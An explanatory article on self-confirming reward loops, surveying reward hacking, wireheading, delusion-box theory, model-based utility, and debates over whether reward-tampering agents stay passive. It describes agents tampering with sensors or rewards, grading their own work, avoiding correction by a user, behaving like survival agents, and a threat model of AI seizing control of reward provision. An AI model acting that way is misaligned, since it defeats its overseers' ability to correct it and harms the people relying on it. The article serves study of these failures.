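# Self-Confirming Reward Loops: Can Simulated Success Trap a Learning Agent?

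## What a self-confirming loop is and how it forms

A self-confirming loop is a feedback loop in which a learning agent's own outputs or choices produce the evidence that it is succeeding. Ordinarily that evidence comes from the world, as when a robot reaches for a mug and either holds it or drops it. In a self-confirming loop, some or all of the evidence comes from something the agent can influence, such as its camera, its practice simulator or its own marking of its answers, and the agent learns from it in the same way. Researchers have looked for such loops in mathematical models, game-playing programs, robots, language models, animals and people.

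Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The agent is whatever takes the actions. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into its next action. The reward is a number, and training adjusts the policy to make it as large as possible over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

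A robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible can do well by pushing things under the table, even though its designers want a clean house with everything in its place. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The observed reward depends on sensors, a computer program and often people who give feedback, and any of these can go wrong.

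Real practice is slow and expensive, so many agents practise in a learned simulator, also called a world model. This is a neural network trained on recordings of an environment to predict the result of each action. An agent can play thousands of games inside those predictions without playing the real one, but it also picks up their mistakes. To detect these mistakes, it needs an outside check, meaning feedback whose errors do not depend on the agent, such as a real trial, a known answer or an independent verifier.

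### Reward hacking, wireheading and model exploitation

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. The standard example is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to win races and used the game's score as the reward, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the boat learned to circle in a lagoon and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarises a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a stand-in reward is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The boat's score fails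 that test. The boat does hit the targets and the game counts them correctly, so the only mistake is the designers' choice of what to reward.

In wireheading, an agent gets high reward by taking control of the signal or measurement that indicates it. The term comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. They distinguish this kind of tampering, which affects the inputs to the reward function, from tampering with the function itself, such as by rewriting the program that computes the agent's score.

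The meaning of "wireheading" varies between papers. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) treats "wireheading" and "reward tampering" as two names for direct manipulation of the reward channel, while Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, class wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. Reward hacking and tampering are also hard to separate in practice. In one well-known experiment, people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding it. Africa and Ting list this as reward hacking, but it is very close to placing a picture in front of the camera, which Everitt and colleagues would count as tampering with inputs.

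Model exploitation is behaviour that scores well in a learned simulator only because the simulator is wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulator of the game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing and put out fireballs that were already forming. Moving that way doesn't have this effect in the real game, so a policy that depends on it fails there.

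Self-confirming feedback can arise without a badly chosen score or tampering. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so the expert's choice is perfect evidence of the prize's location. When the model has to choose without the expert's knowledge, it picks box 1 at random, then treats its own pick as it would the expert's, as proof that the prize is in box 1. The probability it assigns to the prize being there rises from 50% to 100% before either box is opened.

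Ortega and colleagues propose treating the agent's own action as an intervention, which has consequences but gives no evidence about what was already true. The probability then stays at 50% until the box is open and the contents are visible. The deluded model cannot use the contents properly because it gave the frog a probability of zero. If a frog appears, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) requires dividing zero by zero.

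### Three separate claims

The inference from "the agent feeds itself success" to "the agent is trapped" rests on three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the agent grows more certain. This can be measured as a probability rising towards 100% if the agent keeps explicit probabilities, or as its choices concentrating on a few actions if it has only a policy. Another claim is that the agent becomes harder to correct. Testing this requires applying a correction, such as real failures or a changed reward, and comparing how much of it the agent needs with how much is needed by an agent that was never in the loop. The last claim, called lock-in, is that the agent never leaves the loop, however long the same kind of training continues. A training run that ends with the agent still in the loop does not establish lock-in, because the agent might have left with more training.

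In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a single-author preprint, Metoyer (2026) used a standard method to train agents on a small grid puzzle: pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the goal within 640 steps. The agents also received reward for relieving three artificial needs. These needs built up over time, and agents relieved them by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. In half of the runs, agents could also take an extra action that reset all three needs at once. Agents solved the puzzle in 2 of the 80 runs with that action and in 71 of the 80 without it.

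Metoyer found that the agents' policies were close to random. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was between 1.84 and 1.94, and a perfectly even spread over the seven actions gives 1.946. In one setting, the agents pressed the button less often than chance. So these agents were stuck, at least for the two million steps of training, even though they had not come to strongly favor any action. In one of the settings, a penalty of 0.1 per press led all 20 runs to solve the puzzle, while a penalty of 0.01 led only 3 of 20 to do so. Because the penalty applied from the first step of training, this shows that a modest penalty can keep agents out of the trap, but not that it can free an agent already in it.

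### Simulated wins counted as evidence

An invented example makes the difference between the claims exact. An agent has a new method for some task. It succeeds in 90% of real attempts if the method works, and in 30%, by luck, if it doesn't. Initially, the probability that the method works is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies these odds after each result by the probability of that result if the method works, divided by its probability if the method does not work. A real success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a real failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7.

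Now suppose the agent practises in a simulator that reports a win equally often in both cases, say 95 times in 100. The multiplier for a simulated win is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the probability stays at 20% however many simulated wins the agent sees. The agent goes wrong when it counts simulated wins as real ones and multiplies by 3 each time.

| Simulated wins counted as real | Odds that the method works | Probability | Real failures needed to bring it below even odds |
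|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | none |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% | 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98.4% | 3 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 4 | 99.99% | 5 |

After five simulated wins, a first real failure lowers the agent's confidence from about 98% to 90%, a second lowers it to 55%, and a third to 15%. An agent that had given the simulated wins their proper weight would be at about 3% after the first failure.

Each simulated win makes the agent more certain and takes a little over half a real failure to undo. The agent isn't yet permanently trapped, because enough real failures will always bring down the odds that the method works, provided that they occur and new simulated wins don't offset them. Suppose the method does not work, and the agent makes ten real attempts with the typical result of three successes and seven failures. Those results alone divide the odds by about 30,000. If the agent also counts one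 simulated win for each real attempt, the ten wins multiply the odds by 59,049, and the odds end up nearly doubled. Or the agent may decide at 98% that further real attempts are a waste of time, and then it sees no failures at all. The agent would stay in the loop if it kept counting simulated wins alongside real results or stopped making real attempts. High confidence matters only insofar as it leads to one of these outcomes.

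The harm here comes from counting uninformative results as evidence, not from repetition itself. An agent that weighs its simulated wins correctly can run any number of simulations without harm. Even a flawed simulator can provide some evidence. If it reported a win 95% of the time for a method that works and 80% of the time for one that does not, five wins in a row would correctly raise the probability that the method works from 20% to 37%.

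Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derive the same error for a person talking to an agreeable chatbot. The person states a guess about some pattern, the chatbot makes up an example that fits the guess, and the person treats the example as an independent sample of the world. Averaged over all the guesses the person might have started with, the probabilities are the same after the exchange as before it, so on average the person gets no closer to the truth. But each individual keeps receiving examples that fit one particular guess and grows steadily more confident in it. This can happen even when the person reasons without bias, because they are wrong about where the examples come from.

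In a test of this idea, 557 people had three rounds to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three must be even. When the chatbot offered sequences that fitted the participant's guess, 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. When it offered random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. All these sequences were meant to obey the true rule, so choosing which valid examples to show was enough to mislead people. The evidence is stronger for the effect on confidence than for the effect on finding the rule, because 14.1% found it when the chatbot offered sequences chosen to contradict their guess, which is not significantly different from 8.4%.

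Software agents get uninformative "wins" in simpler ways. A web search nearly always returns something, even when the answer it is meant to support is wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) gives this as the reason agents with search tools become overconfident. A code interpreter at least produces error messages. In a simulation in *Belief sharing* (2024), two agents with a weak initial belief about an object's location passed the belief back and forth and became more confident in it without any new evidence.

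### How the loop closes

An agent can control its inputs. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the dungeon game NetHack, where one task is to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agent almost never left the first level. It waited for a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, then killed and ate it. While hallucinating, it stayed near another creature until that creature looked like the Oracle. The success check was based only on appearance, so the task counted as complete. The agent had learned, in their phrase, to "dream of the goal state". Part of the reward came from a language model's preferences, and when Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to that model without much changing their meaning, the agent learned to go down and look for the Oracle.

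Choosing which data to see can have a similar effect, even when none of the data is altered. In the original 2-4-6 task, from 1960, the rule was "increasing numbers". People who suspected "even numbers going up by two" mostly tried sequences such as 8-10-12. These also fitted the actual rule, so people were correctly told yes each time, and the tests could not have exposed their mistake.

Practice in a flawed simulator is worse than you would expect from the simulator's average accuracy. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the simulator rewards, and so towards situations where its errors favour the agent, as with the fireballs in Doom.

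When an agent plays against itself, a win shows only that it can beat its current self. Training on such wins often works. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by self-play. Over 40 days it rediscovered the standard corner openings of human players, then dropped some of them in favor of its own, which professionals now study. The rules of Go determine who wins, and the players cannot change them. That protection can be lost when one learner also sets the conditions for another. Dharna and colleagues describe a robotics experiment in which one program set the task difficulty for two agents and was rewarded for the gap between their scores. The program appeared to tell the agents apart, and made the task easy for the agent whose success increased its reward and hard for the other.

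Finally, an agent can grade its own work. Africa and Ting trained a language model to summarise text, using the model's own grades as the reward. The reward rose almost to the maximum, but the quality of the summaries, by an external measure, stayed near 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the external measure was used as the reward instead, quality was about 0.20.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

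Africa and Ting prove that if some action yields the maximum reward in every situation, and honest work always yields less, the best policy takes that action. The proof does not establish whether any real learner meets these assumptions, or whether a given learner will find the action. Training can produce a policy very different from the best one. In Metoyer's puzzle, a failed episode can earn at most 0.75, while the best solutions he computed with the reset action available earned at least 1.46 on every layout he checked. The reward therefore favoured solving the puzzle, but the agents failed to learn how.

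Experiments provide the best evidence about causes because researchers can switch a loop on and off while holding everything else fixed, but they mostly use small set-ups and cover short periods. Collected anecdotes prove that something can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, since people write down what surprised them. Evidence from AI systems in use is realistic and large in scale, but there is seldom an otherwise identical system without the loop for comparison. Animals and people live with their loops far longer than any training run lasts, but they learn by different means, so each parallel needs its own argument. Only a proof could establish that an agent never leaves a loop, because every observation ends, and the proof would apply only to the learner it describes.

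## Formal results on agents that can set their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own observations if they could. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. Such an agent starts with a probability for every computer program that could be producing its observations, drops the programs that the evidence contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff under those that remain. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for theory because it plans perfectly, so bad planning can't be the reason if it deceives itself.

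A delusion box is a function that sits between the agent and the world and can alter each observation before the agent receives it. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes the program that the box runs. The program passes observations through unaltered until the agent changes it. The box represents any way an agent could change its own inputs, from holding a picture in front of its camera to reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. The agent does not initially know that the box exists, but it can find out by exploring.

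Ring and Orseau compare four agents that seek, respectively, reward, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge. The agents differ only in their utility, a number each computes from its history, and in how they weigh the near future against the far future.

### The threshold for the reward-seeking agent

Each observation the reward-seeking agent receives consists of a reward between 0 and 1 and some other information about the world. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of future steps. If the agent finds the box, it can program the box to replace every reward with a 1.

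How sure must the agent be before it tries? Let P be its probability that the box exists and r its average reward per step without the box. Trying to use the box yields 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so it is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone yields r if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

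P > P × r + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that averages a reward of 0.6 without the box uses it once P exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At an average of 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the agent earns nothing without the box, the threshold is 0.5. Doing well at the task delays the switch to the box, but prevents it only if the agent already gets the maximum reward.

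The agent may well switch earlier, because the derivation assumes the worst about the box and the best about a world without one. If honest work earns r whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box earns 0, the agent switches as soon as P exceeds r, which is 0.6 or 0.9 in the two examples. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough.

The same comparison applies at every later step. A reward of 1 is the maximum, so the agent has no reason to stop using the box while the box works. This is the closest the argument comes to showing lock-in, and it assumes that the world cannot delete or alter the agent. Ring and Orseau separately consider agents that lack this protection.

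Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis with accompanying software, simulated simplified versions of these agents on grids of tiles. A reward-seeking agent explored normally, looking for a tile that dispensed reward, until it came within six steps, the limit of its planning, of another tile that would make all its later observations maximally rewarding if it stepped there. The agent went straight to that tile and afterwards stopped doing anything useful. Real agents also plan only a limited number of steps ahead, so an opportunity to tamper with their inputs may not affect their behavior until they happen to come within that range.

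### Agents that must blind themselves

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when its observations indicate that it has reached the goal. Each step of delay halves this value. Suppose the box can produce the right observations in two steps, while really reaching the goal takes five. Using the box is worth at least P × 1/4 and really reaching the goal is worth 1/32, so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 1/8, and possibly at lower values. If the real route is only one step longer than the fake one, the threshold is 1/2. If the two are equally long, the argument doesn't show that the agent would use the box. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle had a similar weakness, since its success check also depended on appearances.

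The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Ring and Orseau argue that it will discover the delusion box long before it understands the rest of the world. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the possibilities the agent still considers, so a hypothesis with a starting probability of 1/8 takes about three errors to establish, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes about ten. "There is a delusion box" is true of many possible worlds, so it starts with a much higher probability than any exact description of the real one. Once the agent believes it has a box, it can set the box to show the same observation forever and never make another error.

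Both of these agents have to give up their view of the world, because they seek a particular sequence of observations and the box must replace the real observations with it. The reward-seeking agent can overwrite only the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent which shares its camera with the program that computes its reward has some reason to keep the camera clear, since it needs the view for planning. It does not have that reason if the program uses a separate sensor.

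Wireheading therefore need not involve any false belief. A reward-seeking cleaning robot could know that the mug is in pieces on the floor, that the box is writing its reward, and that its designers would object, and still act the same way, because its utility counts only the number it receives. The model that took its own choice of box as proof of the prize's location made a mistake, which could have been corrected by treating that choice properly. More evidence would not change the reward-seeking agent's behaviour, because it is already highly confident, and correct, that the reward-writing box exists and works. Someone would have to take away the box or change what the agent maximises.

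The self-blinded agents also may not be mistaken about what they have done. But if the world later changes or someone tries to warn them, they cannot learn of it through their observations.

### What the arguments leave open

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard (2012) says in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments for the three agents that use the box have the form of proofs but are not complete proofs.

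Ring and Orseau assume that the agent finds the box and that exploration has already raised P past the threshold. Hibbard agrees that exploring can bring P as close to 1 as necessary. But Aslanides cites a 2010 result by Orseau that AIXI, an ideal planner, explores too little to guarantee that it eventually acts optimally. An agent that expects little from investigating its own sensors might never learn that it could control them. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what an agent would do with a box it knows about than as a prediction that every capable agent will end up using one.

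### Knowledge-seeking agents and the noisy TV

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite goal to the prediction-seeking agent. Its utility is higher when its history was less probable in advance, and a history is less probable when it rules out more of the programs that could be running the world. The agent therefore aims to rule out as many of these programs as possible by a fixed future time.

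The delusion box, which lets an agent program its own inputs, is of little use to a knowledge-seeking agent. Seeing the output of its own program can at most confirm that the box exists, because the agent would see the same output in every possible world with such a box. The agent has to observe the real world to tell those worlds apart, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently, although it may use it occasionally. Their formal statement covers only an optimal version of the agent that already knows how the world works. They expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly, and they suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

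An agent that values improbable observations can watch television static forever, since it can't predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Aslanides demonstrated it by putting a noise source next to the starting position in a ten-by-ten grid. The source produced random observations from such a large set that each one was less probable than anything the agent could expect to find by exploring. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise incessantly.

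Ring and Orseau's agent is of the same general type, since it chooses actions that make its inputs as unpredictable as possible. The problem does not show up in their analysis because they treat every possible world as a deterministic program, so the agent learns from any surprise by ruling out some programs. In a world with real randomness, an agent can be surprised without learning anything. For example, a screen that shows one of 256 equally likely symbols at every step delivers 8 bits of surprise each time, but once the agent knows that the symbols are random, it learns nothing more from them.

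The standard reply is to reward learning instead of surprise. Aslanides tested a third agent, whose utility was how much an observation reduced its uncertainty about which world it was in. Watching noise left that uncertainty unchanged, so the agent ignored the noise source and explored normally. On a grid without the noise source, it visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable tiles within 200 steps. With a simpler model, in which it had to learn only the dispenser's location, the average was 77.2%, because the agent wandered at random after finding the dispenser.

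This answers the objection in small worlds, but planning time in Aslanides's implementation grows with the square of the number of possible worlds the agent considers. To recognise noise, the agent also needs at least one hypothesis that allows for a random source. Without one, it may keep looking for a pattern.

Hibbard (2015) suggests in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the knowledge-seeking agent may avoid the box only if the box's programs can't produce random output. If they can, the agent can use the box as a noisy TV, giving itself random input whenever it likes. An agent that values only reduced uncertainty should still gain nothing from that input.

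Hibbard also objects more broadly to knowledge-seeking agents, even those that always observe the real environment. Designers want agents for many different jobs, and an agent that seeks only knowledge may take harmful steps to get it. He suggests limiting knowledge-seeking to a training period, after which the agent would switch to the utility its designers care about.

### Utility defined over a model of the world

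In Hibbard's own proposal, the agent computes its utility in two steps. It first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then scores the state of the world as the model represents it. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid a delusion that kept him from knowing how they really were.

In one of his two worked examples, the agent can directly observe a switch that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent gets 1 point whenever its last guess matches the switch's current value. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875 points per step. It can also overwrite its view of the switch, but then it has to guess blindly and averages 0.5, so it keeps watching. If the points had depended on matching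 the observation instead of the switch, the agent could have overwritten the observation with its own guess each time and averaged 1.

The proposal assumes that designers know enough about the world in advance to describe what they want in it. If the utility depends on whether a man named John Smith is healthy, the agent has to find something in its learned model that corresponds to John Smith and his health. It may find nothing, or several candidates. Hibbard accepts that the method therefore cannot work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work for machines designed to act in the physical world. He also accepts that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents. The agent's incentive to keep observing also depends on some uncertainty. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its observations, so it loses nothing by covering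 its sensors.

The model has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013) responds to this concern in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, arguing that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point, but such errors usually cause visible failures, while a model that is wrong about the agent's own sensors could hide failures.

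Hibbard proves that the agent would not rewrite its utility so that the box would satisfy it, if three conditions hold: the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its current standards, it discounts the future at a constant rate, and the world can neither read nor alter its program. The result also applies to utility that isn't defined over a model. By the same reasoning, a reward-seeking agent that is already using the box would have no reason to repair its utility.

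Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can still wirehead when its utility is based on a model. An agent's sensors are part of the world, so a complete model includes them. A utility function that equals the reward shown by the modelled sensor is technically a function of the world's state, but the agent can maximise it by making the sensor show the maximum reward. To prevent this, the utility function has to depend on the rest of the world and ignore what the agent has done to its sensors.

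### Reward treated as evidence

Everitt and Hutter propose value reinforcement learning to spare designers the work of writing down a utility function. The agent starts with a range of possible utility functions and treats each reward as evidence about which one is true. The reward is then evidence of how valuable something is, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature.

Without a further constraint, the idea fails. Suppose a chess agent isn't sure what its judge wants. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct view, that a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to the view that a loss is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 on both views. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at +1. A reward of +1 after a loss is possible only on the second view, so the probability of that view rises to 100%, and the agent now values the lost game at 1, more than the 0 it would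 get from a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that the unconstrained agent always ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reward-seeking agent would. Unlike the reward-seeking agent, though, this agent comes to believe something false.

The proposed remedy restricts which actions the agent may consider. For any state that an action could lead to, the agent predicts the reward twice, once from its knowledge of how its sensors behave and once from its current beliefs about what is valuable. An action is allowed only if the two predictions agree. After a loss, the chess agent's beliefs about value imply a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3. Fixing the sensor at +1 would make a reward of +1 certain, so the predictions would disagree and the action is not allowed. With an unaltered sensor, the expected value of losing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the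 agent prefers the neutral position.

Under this constraint, any particular reward can still change the agent's beliefs, but the agent can't choose an action because it expects the evidence to push those beliefs in a particular direction. For example, you should learn whether there is milk in the fridge by looking inside, not by deciding to open it.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor: accurate, inverted, fixed at the worst reward, or fixed at the best. The ordinary agent always chose a state with the sensor fixed at the best reward. The constrained agent could choose only allowed actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate sensor.

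The guarantee covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Extending it to longer sequences is an open problem. The guarantee also requires the two sets of predictions to agree wherever the sensors work correctly, so the designer has to build in that agreement. One method uses a few states in which the sensors are known to work. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy simulation, but there is no robust method for realistic cases. The theorem removes only the motive for tampering, so the agent could still damage its sensor by accident.

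### Causal diagrams of tampering

Everitt and colleagues examine several remedies using diagrams in which points represent the agent's decisions, the states of the world and the rewards, and arrows represent causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path does not guarantee that the agent has that reason.

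The paper's running example is a grid in which the designers want the agent to collect diamonds. By mistake, the reward program initially rewards collecting rocks and penalises collecting diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program's settings itself by walking to certain tiles. An ordinary reward-seeking agent sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.

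One way to remove the incentive to change the reward program is to have the agent judge its plans by the program it has now, whatever the program might be later. The agent then has no reason to wirehead, but it may still resist correction. If it foresees that a corrected program would lead it to act differently later, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present program would govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

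In another design, the agent treats the user's instructions as evidence about the true reward. If the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible to learn what to collect. Everitt and colleagues warn that eagerness for information can also be harmful, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates the user.

In one version of the grid, the agent can tamper with its inputs by, in effect, taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The proposed solution adopts Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent then has no reason to fake its view, provided that its beliefs track progress on the task and the reward program interprets them correctly. Otherwise, the agent may find beliefs that the program misinterprets. The agent must also have no motive to change how it forms beliefs, which again requires it to plan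 as though its current way of forming them would stay in place.

These results assume that the reward program and the agent's beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, others can inspect the reward program, because the agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The designs also don't correct a badly chosen reward. The CoastRunners boat would still have circled in its lagoon under any design that kept the game's score as the reward, because circling required no tampering.

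## Arguments over whether an agent that feeds itself success would stay passive

An agent that has set its own reward to the maximum cannot raise it any further. One view is that the agent would then stop acting, so its designers would lose a useful machine but nothing worse would happen. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach expressed this view in a joking tweet as the "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. According to the blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* (2018), the theorem is that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". Bach was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that a very capable AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, could do enormous damage in pursuing it.

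### The case for passivity

A forum post also called *The Lebowski Theorem* argues that an AI sophisticated enough to kill everyone to make more paperclips would have easier ways to get a high reward. It could bribe someone to change its program, copy itself with a reward that is easier to earn, or fire gamma rays at its own memory until its counter showed the maximum. If it took the easiest route to a high number, it would never attempt conquest.

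Aslanides's simulated agent stayed passive once it reached its tile of maximal reward, but nothing in that grid could take the reward away. The argument for passivity assumes an agent that cares about the reported number and not about the paperclips themselves. The agent must also either ignore future reward or, as in the grid, face no threat to it.

Whether such an agent stays passive can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose an agent receives the maximum reward of 1 every day, but each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone switches it off for good. If the agent counts only the next 10 days, the threat lowers its expected total by about 0.055 from a possible 10, so it would lose by giving up even one day's reward to remove the threat. If it counts the next 10,000 days, its expected total is only about 1,000. Going 100 days without reward to halve the daily risk would raise that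 total to about 1,800, even with the full risk during those 100 days.

Saying that such an agent wouldn't "bother" to do more also assumes that it avoids effort for the reason people do. People find effort unpleasant, so they stop when they have enough. An artificial agent has a reason to avoid effort only if effort reduces its reward, and an agent already receiving the maximum reward has plenty of spare capacity to use on keeping it there.

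If the passivity argument were right, removing an agent's motive to tamper with its reward could make things worse, because an agent with a badly chosen goal would keep pursuing it when it might otherwise have become idle.

### The reward-seeking agent as a survival agent

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau drop the assumption that nothing can harm an agent that uses the delusion box. The agent's program is now part of the world, which can read and rewrite it. At each step the agent chooses a program for the box, an ordinary action, and the program it would like to run next. The world returns an observation and the program that will actually run.

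For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step when its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. It looks as far ahead as the reward-seeking agent does.

Their Statement 6 is that the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent in a simple special case. In this case, the agent's program can take only two forms: the original, or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0. The agent can also still see the true reward among its other observations when the box overwrites the reported one, so using the box costs it no information. The argument has three steps:

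1. While the original program runs, the optimal agent makes the box report 1, so its reward is 1.
2. While the simpleton runs, the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is running, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. Since the two agents value the same outcomes equally and look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

Whether the designers wanted the agent to clean floors or win races, its best plan is to keep its program intact. That plan could still look passive, because a survival agent can sit still in a world without threats. It becomes active only where something might alter it.

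The equivalence is exact only for an agent that already knows how its world works. Ring and Orseau find it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will come to behave similarly, but they don't prove it. The argument also depends heavily on the simpleton's reward being 0. If the replacement program left the box reporting 1, the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing by being replaced, while the survival agent would still resist. So the reward-seeking agent protects itself only to preserve the box's setting.

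The agents that have to blind themselves face a harder choice, because they may need to see the world to avoid danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal without the box, unless that is too dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent has a similar conflict, because any new information about threats may bring prediction errors, but they think it may still find the box "quite appealing". Such an agent could end up passive and exposed to threats it can't see.

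### A survival agent can stop exploring

Ring and Orseau claim in Statement 5 that a learning survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, the agent can choose action 1, which is safe, or action 0, which causes the world to delete the agent's program for one step and restore it on the next. Each deletion works as a punishment, and once the agent considers this kind of world probable enough, it never tries action 0 again.

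Suppose the world changes after the agent last tries action 0, so that the action becomes harmless or even useful. The agent will never find out, because only action 0 could reveal the change. Ring and Orseau describe this as a simplistic class of behaviour from which the agent never escapes. This lock-in doesn't require a false reading or a faulty sensor, since the agent's evidence was accurate when it collected it.

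If learning reward-seekers do come to resemble survival agents, they may fall into the same trap. But the result covers only some environments, and a survival agent also has reasons to explore, since understanding dangers helps it avoid them. It should keep exploring wherever it expects that to be safe.

### Securing the source of reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a more alarming conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen explained their reasoning on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward.

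Two models fit everything the agent has seen so far. In the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the "proximal" model it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent discards the distal model and tries to control what the camera sees.

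The argument has six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments that distinguish the two are cheap.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action probably lets it take over the world.
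6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that can be won.

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the paper, and the last two lead to what Cohen calls a fortress around the process that supplies the reward. The agent would always have some remaining risk to guard against, such as a comet, so it would have a use for all the energy it could get. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would leave people no energy for things like growing food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind is probably incompatible with humanity's survival.

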